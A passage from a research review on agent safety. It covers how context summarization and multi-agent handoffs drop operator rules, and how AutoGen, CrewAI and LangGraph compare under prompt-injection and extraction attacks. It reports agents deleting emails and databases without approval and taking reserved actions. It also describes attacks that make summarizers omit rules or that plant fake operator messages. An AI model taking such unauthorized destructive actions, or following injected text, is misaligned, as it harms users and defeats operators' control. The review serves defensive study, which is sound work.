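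When DeepSeek wrote the summaries, violation rates ranged from 33% with Claude as the agent to 93% with DeepSeek as the agent. The agent's model clearly matters once the summary has dropped the rule, so Chen goes too far in attributing the failure to the summarizer and not the agent. But a developer who switches to a cheaper model for summaries can still make an agent less safe without changing the agent's own model.

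A model acting as judge also checked whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it, and in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary dropped it. In the rest of those 315 runs, the agents were cautious anyway or happened to choose another action.

### Company rules and trained norms

Five of Chen's nine rules were specific to an organization: no external email, no purchases above $100, English only, one approved cloud region and one approved channel for status reports. Summarization raised violations of these by an average of 50 points. The other four covered actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number. Violations of those rose by only 6 points on average, and for two of the four rules they didn't rise at all.

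The difference makes sense because an agent can get some rules from its training and others only from the conversation. Models learn in training not to hand out social security numbers, so they tend to refuse whether or not the conversation includes a written policy. Nothing in training indicates that this company caps purchases at $100, so if the summary omits the cap, the agent has no other source for it. An identity check before a refund probably falls in between, since training may teach a model that the check is sensible but not that this desk requires it.

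A safety test that uses only blatantly dangerous requests may show that summarization does almost no harm, even though the agent has lost most of its employer's rules.

### When the summary leaves the rule out on purpose

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested the same idea with longer workflows and a wider range of work. Their agents had a legitimate task and a safe way to finish it. Partway through, a tool appeared that could finish the job faster but that the operator had ruled out. In the main comparison, five models each attempted four tasks five times under three conditions:

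| What the agent received | Runs with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | 0% |
| Summary that kept the rules | 0% |
| Summary without the rules | 87% |

In one task, the operator asks the agent to plan how to undo a failed software release, but not to carry out the plan. If a preliminary check fails, the agent must wait for the person in charge of the release. When the check fails, the agent asks that person what to do if its summary includes these rules, but the same model changes the live system if the summary omits them.

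The middle row shows that an agent can work safely from a shortened history. The 87% covers only the four tasks with the highest violation rates out of ten. Across all ten, the rate was 62%, and on a customer-refund task similar to the refund desk in this report's running example, it was 48%. Besides leaving out the rules, the summaries made other changes. In the release example, the operator had asked for a plan, but the summary gave the objective as recovering the live service and added that "a direct rollback target is available". A summary that still described the job as writing a plan would probably have led to fewer violations.

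Agents sometimes broke the rules even when the rules were fully visible to them. In an earlier part of the study, which used six other tasks, they took the forbidden action in 9% of the runs where it was available.

The researchers, not a summarizer, left these rules out, so the 87% describes what happens after all of them are lost. The next step is to find out how often real summaries omit every rule.

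### What real summaries leave out

The best evidence comes from Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They ran coding agents in OpenCode, an open-source harness, on long tasks that repeatedly fill the context. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch. The first message sets three rules against cheating: don't copy the existing program, don't use the internet, and write your own implementation.

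The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules. By the tenth summary, an average of 1.93 rules were missing, and by the thirtieth, 2.65. Each summary is based on the one before, so a dropped rule is unlikely to return. Rules were lost even though OpenCode specifically instructs the summarizing model to include constraints that should persist.

| Model | Rules dropped per summary (of 3) | Summaries that dropped all three |
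|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The complete loss of safety rules that Ying and colleagues built into their test is normal for GPT-5.3-Codex but never occurred with Claude Opus 4.6. All three models are older, and newer ones may write better summaries.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent, Claude Code. They identified 269 instructions that were still in force when the harness summarized the conversation. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second, stricter judge. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Most safety rules resemble the last two types. For example, "pay nothing until the customer proves their identity" limits how an agent may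 carry out the task "Refund flight 507811".

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse results. The researchers inserted user instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and the shortened versions kept only 17% of the instructions. The test was harder because the instruction usually appeared once, at the very start, and often had little to do with the rest of the conversation, which the researchers had assembled from separate ones. They also included two methods that don't use a summarizing model and kept almost nothing. On one set of tool-using conversations, the better summarizers kept about 90% when the text was only 10,000 tokens long. But artificial conversations don't fully explain the low scores, since no method kept more than 29% when the researchers used real constraints from software bug reports.

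In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) studied the instruction files developers write for coding agents and shortened 20 of them by half, five times in a row. According to an article on their work, *The Compaction Cliff* (2026), standard summarization lost nearly half of the safety-critical rules in the first round, and 10% remained after the fifth.

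These figures vary too widely to give a general rate, but a developer can measure the loss directly by putting a few rules into a long conversation and reading the summary the harness produces.

### From a lost rule to a broken one

A rule missing from a summary does no harm unless the agent then breaks it. Salle and colleagues also checked how often this happened, and found much smaller differences than Chen did. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next summary in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary had dropped it, and in 0.3% where it hadn't. In the real coding sessions, the agent violated seven of the 24 dropped instructions that came up again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%). Both differences are in the expected direction, but either could be due to chance. Summarization can't be the main explanation for Claude Opus 4.6's violations, because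 ten of its 12 rule-breaking runs on two ProgramBench tasks broke a rule before the first summary.

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they start from different situations. Chen ends every session with a request to do the forbidden thing. In real sessions, half of the dropped instructions never became relevant again. The share of rules that an agent loses and then breaks is roughly

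*d* × *o* × *v*,

where *d* is the chance that a summary drops the rule, *o* is the chance that the forbidden action then comes up, and *v* is the chance that the agent takes it. The coding sessions give 0.19 × 0.5 × 0.29, or just under 3%. Agents also broke 19% of the instructions they still had, so the extra harm from the summaries would be nearer 1%.

The result can be quite different when *o* is close to 1, as in an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until told. After the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced it, and the user sent a short message such as "continue". No agent deleted anything before the summary, but agents deleted emails afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and agents deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It had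 kept the instruction in the other 25, and agents deleted emails in two of those (8%). A refund desk is more like the inbox than the coding sessions, because almost every customer asks for the action that the rule restricts.

### Why a task score may not change

Salle and colleagues varied how early the harness summarized, and the task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. A coding agent saves its work in files, so after a summary it can reread them and recover most of what it needs to finish. The ban on using the internet isn't in any of those files, and the scoring tests check only whether the program works.

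The researchers also recalculated the scores, giving zero to every run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the task average however many summaries a run contained. The stricter scores fell from 0.03 below the average in runs with no summary to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. Runs with many summaries are also long runs, which give an agent more time to break a rule, so this doesn't prove that the summaries caused the drop. The results still show that an unchanged task score is poor evidence that an agent is following its rules.

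### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most direct remedy is constraint pinning. The harness stores the rules outside the text being summarized and adds them back word for word after each summary. Chen tested this with all seven models, and violations returned to 0%. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens. Pinning also didn't make the agents refuse too much. They completed 99% of permitted requests, such as a purchase below the limit, compared with 90% when the rule was part of a full conversation.

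Putting a safety rule in a system message that the framework never shortens also protects it from summarization. When Chen put the rule there, summarization caused no increase in violations, but it raised them by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a stored memory, and 33 when it was in a tool's output. Developers may not be able to put every rule in the system message, though, because users set some of them during the conversation.

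Pinning also blocks a type of attack in which someone who controls a document the agent reads adds a line telling the summarizer to leave out policy notes. In one test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a crude version of this line produced no violations, but a version that presented the omission as a way to save space produced a 65% violation rate. Chen tested pinning only against simpler attacks, and the violation rate stayed at 0%. Pinning should also resist the more polished attacks, because the rule never reaches the summarizer.

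Somebody or something has to recognize a rule before the harness can pin it. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any rules to a separate list. It missed 5% to 10% of them, but the share of correct answers on two-choice questions about the rules still rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Rules that the user only implied are harder to catch.

An attacker can also interfere at this earlier stage. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one agent list the user's requirements, then used a digital signature to detect any later change to the list. One malicious line that reached the agent before it wrote the list raised the share of unsafe decisions from 15% to 38% with one model and from 17% to 97% with another. The signature was valid each time because the list was already wrong when it was signed.

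Other text in an agent's context can override a rule even when the rule is present. In the inbox experiment, the researchers repeated the original instruction in the first message after the summary, and agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. *Governance Decay* tested a fake operator message announcing that a new policy had replaced the pinned one, which raised violations from 0% to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as one that no message could override reduced the rate only to 10%. The model can't reliably tell a real operator from an impostor when both appear as text in the same conversation, so changes to the rules need a separate channel that outsiders can't write to.

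Pinning a rule doesn't preserve the facts needed to apply it, such as a customer's failed identity check, so those facts must still be recorded outside the conversation.

### Incidents blamed on summarization

The best-known case happened to Summer Yue, Meta's AI alignment director, in February 2026. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete and to wait for approval, but it began deleting emails without approval. Yue explained that the inbox was large enough to trigger summarization, and that the agent "lost my original instruction" during the compaction (quoted in Willison, 2026). The same approach had worked on a small test inbox.

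That explanation is plausible, but its only support is Yue's own account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to Yue and lists a single news report. To confirm it, someone would need to publish the summary and show that the instruction was missing. The inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, which was modelled on this case, shows that summarization can produce the same result, but not that it did so here. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent went on deleting after Yue sent several new messages telling it to stop, since those messages were too recent for the summary to have removed them. They may have been waiting in a queue that the harness didn't read until the agent had finished, which would be a separate fault.

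The evidence in a second case is weaker. In April 2026, a coding agent in the editor Cursor deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental-management company. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task and doesn't mention summarization. *Cursor AI agent deletes production data due to flawed context summarization*, an entry on the news aggregator PulseAugur, appears to describe the same event but attributes it to Cursor's summaries. Both texts are AI-generated, and neither is a technical investigation.

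Unauthorized deletions also have other causes. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had never authorized. None of these cases establishes how often summarization causes harm outside experiments.

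### Which software did the studies use?

Chen's main results come from a purpose-built harness, but a smaller set of tests used components from real frameworks. Each figure in this table is based on 20 runs.

| Component | Model | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph with a summarizing node | DeepSeek-V4 | 65% |
| Summarizer from LangMem, a LangChain library | DeepSeek-V4 | 95% |
| Summarizer from LangMem, a LangChain library | GLM-5.1 | 70% |
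| AutoGen's buffer of recent messages | DeepSeek-V4 | 100% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, given a ready-made summary | DeepSeek-V4 | 35% |

After summarization, GLM-5.1 had no violations in Chen's own harness and a 70% violation rate with LangMem. The smaller test may have used a different mix of tasks, but a gap that large suggests that the summarizing component strongly affects the violation rate.

However, none of these rows measures a framework's default behavior. The LangGraph and AutoGen components are optional, and AutoGen's buffer truncates the history instead of summarizing it. Chen didn't test CrewAI, the only one of the three that summarizes by default. Salle and colleagues used OpenCode, and Ying and colleagues used their own simulated harness. CrewAI's default could be better or worse than any of the figures above.

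All three studies also tested agents working alone. In a team, a framework may summarize each agent's history separately, so one agent could still have a safety rule that another has lost. Handoffs add another risk, because the delegating agent's description of the task is effectively a summary and could leave out a rule.

Xu and colleagues measured that second kind of loss in a harness they built. Each of their 600 office tasks allowed some actions and reserved others for the user's approval. A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. When supervisors divided the work among other agents, the rate was 11.7% overall, rising from 2.7% with one layer of supervisors to 19.8% with three. More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff. Deeper teams also involved more handoffs and tool calls, so the number of layers may not fully explain the increase.

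As with summaries, losing a restriction didn't always lead to a violation. Teams using only GPT-5.6 Sol lost the restriction in 45% of tasks but seldom violated it. When Sol supervised and the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano did the work, the rate of reserved actions was 25%. A developer who tested only the stronger model would have missed the problem.

A handoff can also mention a rule but weaken it. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent correctly reports that a security approval is missing, but the handoff describes the approval as a formality, and the next agent sends the document. A tester who searched that handoff for the word "approval" would count the rule as preserved. In one of the paper's tests, which used 64 weakened handoffs, agents chose the forbidden action in 85% of runs. When the researchers restored the full description of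 the missing approval and its consequences, none did. The 85% partly reflects the test's design, because the receiving agents were instructed to proceed despite mere warnings.

For a team, pinning therefore has to cover handoffs as well as summaries. Xu and colleagues tested two ways of doing so. In the first, each agent passed a list of permissions to the next, which could only narrow it. This stopped every reserved action, but the agents narrowed the permissions so much that the system blocked up to 55% of the calls the tasks required. In the second, a separate component turned the user's original request into a rule for each tool, stored the rules outside the team and checked every call against them. This reduced reserved actions with every combination of models, and the share of completed tasks fell by only 1.6 percentage points. At the refund desk, the same check would compare each payment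 with the original instructions, regardless of what the travel agent had written in the handoff.

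## Is the same model less safe under AutoGen, CrewAI or LangGraph?

A model can behave less safely under one framework than under another, but published comparisons differ on which framework is worse. CrewAI did worse than AutoGen in one study and better in another. LangGraph did better than CrewAI in a third, which didn't test AutoGen. All of these studies compare whole systems, so each result reflects both the framework's defaults and how the researchers arranged the agents, worded the attacks and scored the outcomes.

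### 130 attacks on a student help desk

For *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) built the same university help desk in both AutoGen and CrewAI. In each version, an orchestrator agent received the request and six specialist agents handled matters such as course registration and student accounts. The agents could query a database of invented student records, search the web and run Python code in a container.

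The researchers, from Cal Poly Pomona, tested 13 attacks on five models under both frameworks, for a total of 130 cases. Seven attacks were attempts to extract information about the system itself, such as the agents' instructions and tools. The others were attempts to reach restricted network addresses, search files for secrets, manipulate a database query or obtain a student's record.

The AutoGen system refused 34 of its 65 attacks (52.3%), and the CrewAI system refused 20 (30.8%). The table breaks this down by model.

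| Model | Refused under AutoGen (of 13) | Refused under CrewAI (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 5 |
| Grok 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Nova Pro | 8 | 4 |

Every model refused more attacks under AutoGen than under CrewAI, but Grok 2 and Nova Pro account for ten of the 14 extra refusals. Without those two, the gap in refusal rates falls from 21.5 percentage points to about 10. Grok 2 tied for the most refusals under AutoGen and had the fewest under CrewAI, so testers who used only one framework could have reached opposite conclusions about it, depending on which they chose.

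### How certain is the 21.5-point gap?

If all 130 cases were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.523 × 0.477 / 65 + 0.308 × 0.692 / 65) ≈ 0.084,

or 8.4 points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 5 to 38 points, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the gap very uncertain.

The cases aren't independent, though, because the same 13 attacks and five models appear under both frameworks. It is better to compare them in pairs:

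| Outcome for the same attack and model | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The attack succeeded under both frameworks | 31 |
| Both systems refused | 20 |
| The attack succeeded only under CrewAI | 14 |
| The attack succeeded only under AutoGen | 0 |

If the two systems were equally safe, each of the 14 split pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 14 going the same way would be 2 × 0.5¹⁴, or about one in 8,000. Accounting for the pairing also narrows the interval to about 12 to 32 points.

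That calculation still treats the 65 pairs as independent, which they aren't. A model that reveals one agent's instructions will probably reveal another's, so the seven information attacks partly repeat the same test. Anyone predicting the result for a different model effectively has five observations, one for each model tested. The interval based on those five is about 1 to 42 points.

Each combination also ran only once. A model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next, and a single run can't show how often that happens. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a privacy test of other harnesses, repeated runs exposed leaks that the first run had missed. Still, random variation alone would be unlikely to produce 14 splits in one direction and none in the other. The two systems probably did differ, at least with these models and attacks, but the statistics can't show whether the framework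 caused the difference.

### Comparisons with other rankings

*SADF* (Synthetic Agent Deception Framework, 2026), an open-source test suite, found the opposite order, with fewer successful attacks on CrewAI than on AutoGen. It ran each of 32 attacks 20 times in each of four frameworks, using simulated tools and Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout. The attacks compromised 11.9% of runs with CrewAI, 18.1% with LangChain, 20.0% with AutoGen and 31.1% with SmolAgents.

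Each framework's rate comes from 640 runs, but those runs repeat the same 32 attacks, so they are much less informative than runs of 640 different attacks would be. SADF also tested the model without a framework, and the attacks succeeded 15.6% of the time. That test ran each attack only once, so 15.6% is five successes out of 32. CrewAI's lower rate is therefore weak evidence that it makes the model safer than using no framework.

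The SADF repository also contains earlier fabricated data, including figures, findings and a table of attacks, in folders marked as superseded. According to the project's description, no submission cites that material, and the current results come from logged runs. Labelling the old files is better than deleting them, but the earlier fabrication is still a good reason for an independent rerun before relying on the project's ranking.

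In a third comparison, *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested LangGraph and seven other agent systems, all with the open model Qwen2.5-32B. They turned 91 factual questions into multi-turn research tasks, then gradually introduced 14 types of attack through channels such as documents, tool results and messages between agents. They recorded a security break if, for example, the agent used a tool without permission, treated an outsider's text as an instruction from someone in authority, or adopted a goal planted by the attacker.

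The average break rate was 0.29 for LangGraph (standard deviation 0.04) and 0.48 for CrewAI (standard deviation 0.06). AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent unrelated to AutoGen, had the highest rate at 0.51. The researchers repeated part of the test with a second model and reported that the rates changed but the relative differences between the systems remained.

But some of the published figures contradict each other. In one table, ordinary prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in the user's message, breaks each of the eight systems in at least 30% of runs. In the text, the average for the same attack under the same standard settings is below 20%. They can't both be right, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The gap between LangGraph and CrewAI is large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates are doubtful.

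The table shows the three comparisons, with Nguyen and Husain's refusal rates converted to attack success rates. Higher figures are worse in every row.

| Comparison | What it counts | AutoGen | CrewAI | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Husain | Attacks that succeeded | 47.7% | 69.2% | Not tested |
| *SADF* | Runs compromised | 20.0% | 11.9% | Not tested |
| Puppala and colleagues | Average rate of security breaks | Not tested | 48% | 29% |

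Only rates in the same row can be meaningfully compared, because the studies used different models and attacks and counted different things. CrewAI's rate, for example, ranges from 11.9% to 69.2%. AutoGen and LangGraph each did better than CrewAI in some study, but that doesn't show which of the two is safer.

### A swarm and a hierarchy

Nguyen and Husain's AutoGen help desk was a swarm, in which any agent could hand the conversation to another. Their CrewAI help desk was a hierarchy, in which the orchestrator assigned subtasks to specialists that never communicated directly with one another.

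Nguyen and Husain suggest three reasons why the swarm refused more. An agent in a swarm has to request each handoff explicitly, which gives its model another chance to refuse. The next agent also receives the whole conversation, including the user's original words. Finally, an attacker may have to get past several agents that each judge the request separately, whereas a hierarchy depends heavily on the orchestrator.

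The second reason is the most plausible, since a specialist in a CrewAI hierarchy may receive only the orchestrator's description of the task, without the wording that would reveal an attack. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) raises the same concern, as a hypothesis, about agents that carry out narrow instructions without the full context.

This can't explain the whole gap, though. In three of the attacks, the CrewAI version included an instruction to the orchestrator not to delegate, so no specialist was supposed to be involved. Those three attacks produced four of the 14 cases in which only the CrewAI system failed.

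The developer also chooses the layout. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested teams with a central orchestrator and teams that take turns in a fixed order, using both layouts in AutoGen and in CrewAI. If the hierarchy caused the extra failures at the help desk, a developer might get the same failures by building a hierarchy in AutoGen. A fair test would run the same set of layouts in each framework, so that the effects of layout and framework could be measured separately.

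*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) did both, though it measured privacy leaks during ordinary tasks instead of resistance to attacks. The study first varied the layout within LangGraph, using 485 scenarios and the model Qwen3-32B. Each scenario began with two agents, and the larger layouts added others that were not allowed to receive the private information.

In systems of seven agents, private information reached an added agent in 35.3% of scenarios when one coordinator managed six workers, 44.1% when all seven could communicate freely, and 49.9% in a hierarchy with two levels of coordinators. The 95% intervals for the lowest and highest rates don't overlap. The share of scenarios with any unauthorized disclosure stayed between about 61% and 63% across all the layouts, so the layout mainly affected which agents received the information.

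They then compared eight frameworks, keeping the model and layout fixed. Leakage ranged from 21.0% to 43.4% among AutoGen, LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI, with CrewAI the lowest. It was below 0.7% in Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). The highest rate was roughly 150 times the lowest.

A gap that wide needs an explanation before anyone treats it as a safety ranking. The researchers looked for leaks in seven places, including messages between agents, shared memory and logs. Private information has fewer ways to spread in a framework that writes less to those places. That may be a real advantage, but the gap could also exist because the software collecting the evidence captured less from some frameworks than from others.

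### Different words for the same attack

Nguyen and Husain say their prompts are identical across models and frameworks, but their published prompts differ between AutoGen and CrewAI for 11 of the 13 attacks. Some differences are hard to avoid because AutoGen transfers control and CrewAI delegates tasks. Others change what is being tested, as in one information attack where the CrewAI prompt targeted the orchestrator and the AutoGen prompt targeted a specialist.

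Only two attacks used the same wording under AutoGen and CrewAI, which gives ten pairs of cases across five models. These attacks succeeded in five of the ten cases under AutoGen and seven under CrewAI, and both extra successes were against Nova Pro. This difference is in the same direction as the overall result, but two cases from one model are very little evidence.

One of those two prompts is also a poor test of safety. The researchers describe it as a request for legitimate student data, meant to check the access controls before more serious attempts, but they counted the agent's compliance as a successful attack. If the person asking was entitled to the record, refusing was unhelpful but still raised the refusal rate.

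The 14 extra successes under CrewAI are spread over 12 of the 13 attacks, so a consistent difference in wording could explain them, but a single badly worded prompt can't. Many of the CrewAI prompts contain a firm instruction in capital letters about whether to delegate, while most of the AutoGen versions make a plainer request. Running each version of each prompt under both frameworks would have separated the effect of the wording from that of the framework, but it would have doubled the number of cases.

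### What counts as a refusal?

Nguyen and Husain counted a run as a refusal if an agent declined the request or if the run made no progress towards the attacker's goal, including when agents repeated themselves or kept transferring the request to one another. They noticed such stalls especially with Nova Pro, one of the two models that account for most of the gap, but don't report how many of its refusals were stalls.

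An agent that stalls has done no harm, so it is reasonable to count the run as a failed attack. But calling the stall a refusal overstates the system's protection, because the agent may comply if the run continues, and in AutoGen the length of a run depends on the stopping rule. At a refund desk, the same loop could also keep a legitimate customer from getting a refund.

Errors in the other direction are possible too. When an attack told Grok 2 to search for secrets in files, the CrewAI system returned a made-up string containing an encoded "Hello world!" The researchers recorded this as a successful attack, although no secret had leaked. The case is one of the 14 that separate the frameworks. They also counted an attempted attack as successful if an outside safeguard blocked it, but counted a block by the framework's own validation as a defense. Two runs in which the model did the same thing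 could therefore receive opposite scores, depending on which software stopped the action.

*SADF* shows how much the scoring method can matter. An early version of its scoring searched each reply for phrases that indicated a successful attack, and gave success rates of 90% to 100% for the Claude models. But those models often quoted the attack while explaining why they wouldn't carry it out. When the scoring stopped counting these refusals as successes, the rates fell to 22% for Claude Haiku and 16% for Claude Sonnet. The correction lowered the rates by around 70 percentage points or more, while the gap between AutoGen and CrewAI in *SADF* is only 8 points.

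A low attack success rate, like a low harm rate, can mean that a system gets little done. Nguyen and Husain partly addressed this by confirming that both help desks could answer ordinary queries, such as a request for an account balance. Kavathekar and colleagues went further by adding 100 harmless tasks to their 300 attacks, so that their robustness score could reflect both safety and usefulness.

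### Attacks, models and versions

More than half of the attacks on the help desk tried to extract the system's own instructions, tools or membership. SADF covers a wider range, including false information planted in memory, malicious documents and misuse of an agent's legitimate permissions. A framework could protect its instructions poorly and still handle malicious documents well, so the two rankings of AutoGen and CrewAI could each be correct for the attacks tested.

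The choice of attacks can hide differences in safety between frameworks. In SADF, attempts to plant false memories failed in all 240 runs across the four frameworks, so a test using only those attacks would have shown no difference between them. Two attacks involving files worked at least once in every system. SmolAgents was the only framework singled out for the misuse of legitimate permissions, which succeeded in 13 of its 80 runs.

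Puppala and colleagues also found that the systems had different weaknesses. By their labels, CrewAI had a break rate of at least 30% for six of the 14 attack types, including poisoned documents, abuse of code execution and attempts to run up costs. LangGraph reached that threshold for only two, one of which was confusion between agents' roles. CrewAI stayed below 30% for that attack. If the labels are right, CrewAI could look safer than LangGraph in a test that concentrated on role confusion.

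The models also differ. The help desk ran on older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, while SADF's framework tests used only Claude Sonnet 4.6. The framework's effect ranged from one extra refusal to six across the help desk's five models, so there is little reason to expect a sixth model to match the average.

The software may also have changed between the studies. The help desk used Swarm teams, which suggests it ran on Microsoft's rewritten AutoGen. SADF's tests date from 2026, after these frameworks had changed further.

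### Switching off memory, retries and delegation

Of these comparisons, a small set of experiments by Puppala and colleagues comes closest to testing a single setting. They took two of their agents, which they don't name, and switched off three features in turn.

- Without lasting memory writes, breaks caused by poisoned documents and manipulated plans fell by up to 35%.
- Without retries by the planning component, the agents were "significantly" less exposed to attacks that run up costs. The paper gives no figure for this.
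- The paper reports no result for switching off delegation.

The memory result makes sense, because an agent can save a false statement from a document and rely on it in later decisions, even when the document is no longer in the conversation. Without memory writes, the attacker has to show the model the statement again. AutoGen's memory store and CrewAI's crew memory are off by default, so this risk probably arises mainly when a developer turns memory on.

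"Up to 35%" is the largest reduction, though, and the paper doesn't give the average or the number of runs. It also doesn't report whether the agents became worse at their legitimate tasks.

The retry result is less surprising, since an agent that makes fewer attempts spends less money. It doesn't show whether retries cause other harm, such as duplicate payments. It also covers only retries in the agent's planning loop, not the automatic retries of model calls or failed steps that a framework may add.

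In a separate test, the researchers loosened one kind of setting at a time, for example by giving agents more tools, allowing more retries or weakening the sandbox that isolates their code.

| Type of attack | Break rate, standard settings | Break rate, looser settings |
|---|---|---|
| Running up costs | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Abusing code execution | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Exploiting delegation | 0.18 | 0.46 |

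Looser settings changed the rates by less than 0.10 for poisoned documents and manipulated plans, but had a large effect on some other attacks.

The increases in the table range from 0.23 to 0.28, while the gap between CrewAI and LangGraph is 0.19. These figures aren't directly comparable, because each increase applies to a single type of attack and the gap is an average over all 14. Still, they suggest that a carelessly configured LangGraph system could be less safe than a carefully configured CrewAI one. The paper doesn't identify which setting produced each increase, so a developer can't use the table to decide which setting to tighten first.

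In the main comparison, Puppala and colleagues used the same tasks, tools and budgets where they could, but kept differences in retries, tool access or delegation that they considered part of a framework. That is a sensible way to test a framework as supplied, but the gap between CrewAI and LangGraph may come from a few settings that a developer could change in minutes.

### A comparison with fixed limits

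Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) controlled one of those settings in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*. They gave three multi-agent frameworks (Claw-Team, Google's ADK and OpenAI's Agents SDK) the same limits of 30 turns per run and 300 seconds per agent, so different default stopping rules shouldn't explain the results. Claw-Team ran its agents on OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent.

The benchmark contains 210 ordinary workplace tasks, such as processing a refund or reviewing an insurance request. In the main tests, each agent can reach tools and records it isn't supposed to use, but nobody attacks the system. Software checks the full log of each run for violations. For example, a refund agent might complete its task correctly but open another customer's file on the way.

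The setup with Claw-Team and OpenClaw scored lower than the other two on all three safety measures: tool use, access to records and information sharing between agents. The researchers charted the scores without giving exact figures and ran each task once. They attribute the lower scores to OpenClaw's weaker coordination and boundary control.

Other explanations are possible. Claw-Team launched its agents as separate command-line programs, while the other two frameworks ran theirs inside the benchmark's own process. The scoring also penalizes agents that do more work, because they have more chances to lose points even if they break the rules at the same rate per action. Each violation, including repeats, takes 0.15 or 0.30 off a score that starts at 1, so four serious violations bring it to zero regardless of how many permitted actions the agents took.

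The study's three frameworks don't include AutoGen, CrewAI or LangGraph, so its results can't be used to rank them by safety. The results do provide some evidence that frameworks can differ in safety even with the same turn and time limits.

### Attacks that work under both frameworks

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, concluded that most of the weaknesses it tested were "largely framework-agnostic" and came from insecure design, poor configuration and unsafe tools. This seems to contradict the studies above. Before Nguyen and Husain began, Unit 42 had built a three-agent investment assistant in both CrewAI and AutoGen, using the same instructions, models and tools, and tried nine attack scenarios on each version.

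One scenario shows why the framework may make little difference. The assistant had a tool that looked up a transaction by its number but didn't check whether the transaction belonged to the customer asking. Anyone who entered the number of another customer's transaction could see that customer's data. The request looks ordinary, so the model has no obvious reason to refuse it, and changing the framework doesn't fix the tool. The refund tool in Microsoft's AutoGen example has a similar flaw.

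Unit 42 reported that attacks could succeed, but not how often they did. If an attack worked in one of ten attempts under one framework and nine of ten under the other, both would be vulnerable, but the second would be much riskier. Unit 42 also adapted its attack prompts to each framework, as did Nguyen and Husain, whose attacks build on Unit 42's work. The experiment is therefore good evidence that both frameworks have these weaknesses, but it does little to show that they are equally safe.

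Unit 42 also stressed that neither framework was itself vulnerable, though their code may still contain security flaws. Researchers at Check Point, another security company, found a dozen vulnerabilities in popular agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, according to Claroty's podcast episode *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*. Such a flaw can be specific to one framework and version, and an update can fix it without changing the model or the prompts.

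The help desk results are consistent with Unit 42's main conclusion. AutoGen and CrewAI produced the same outcome in 51 of the 65 pairs, and all 13 attacks succeeded with at least one model under each framework. A university that moved its help desk from CrewAI to AutoGen might block more attempts, but it would still have to defend against all 13 attacks.

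## How much of a safety score comes from the software around the model?

When several models are run under several harnesses, researchers can estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the model, the harness, the pairing of the two, and chance. Published results seem to differ widely on how much the harness matters. In one large study, it explained 0.5% of the variation, while in another, changing the harness more than quadrupled one model's attack success rate. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each figure is measured against.

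### Dividing up the variation

Suppose two models each run a refund desk under two harnesses, with these invented harm rates:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Model B | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Average | 20% | 40% | 30% |

The usual method adds up squared distances from the overall average, which is 30. Each harness average is 10 points from that average, and the table has four cells, so the harness contributes 4 × 10² = 400. Each model average is 15 points away, so the model contributes 4 × 15² = 900.

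If the two effects added up, model A under harness X would score 30 − 15 − 10 = 5%. It scores 10%, and the other three cells are also 5 points off their predictions, which adds another 4 × 5² = 100. This part comes from the pairing of model and harness, and statisticians call it the interaction. It arises because switching to harness Y worsens model A's result by 10 points and model B's by 30.

The harness share is the harness's part divided by the total:

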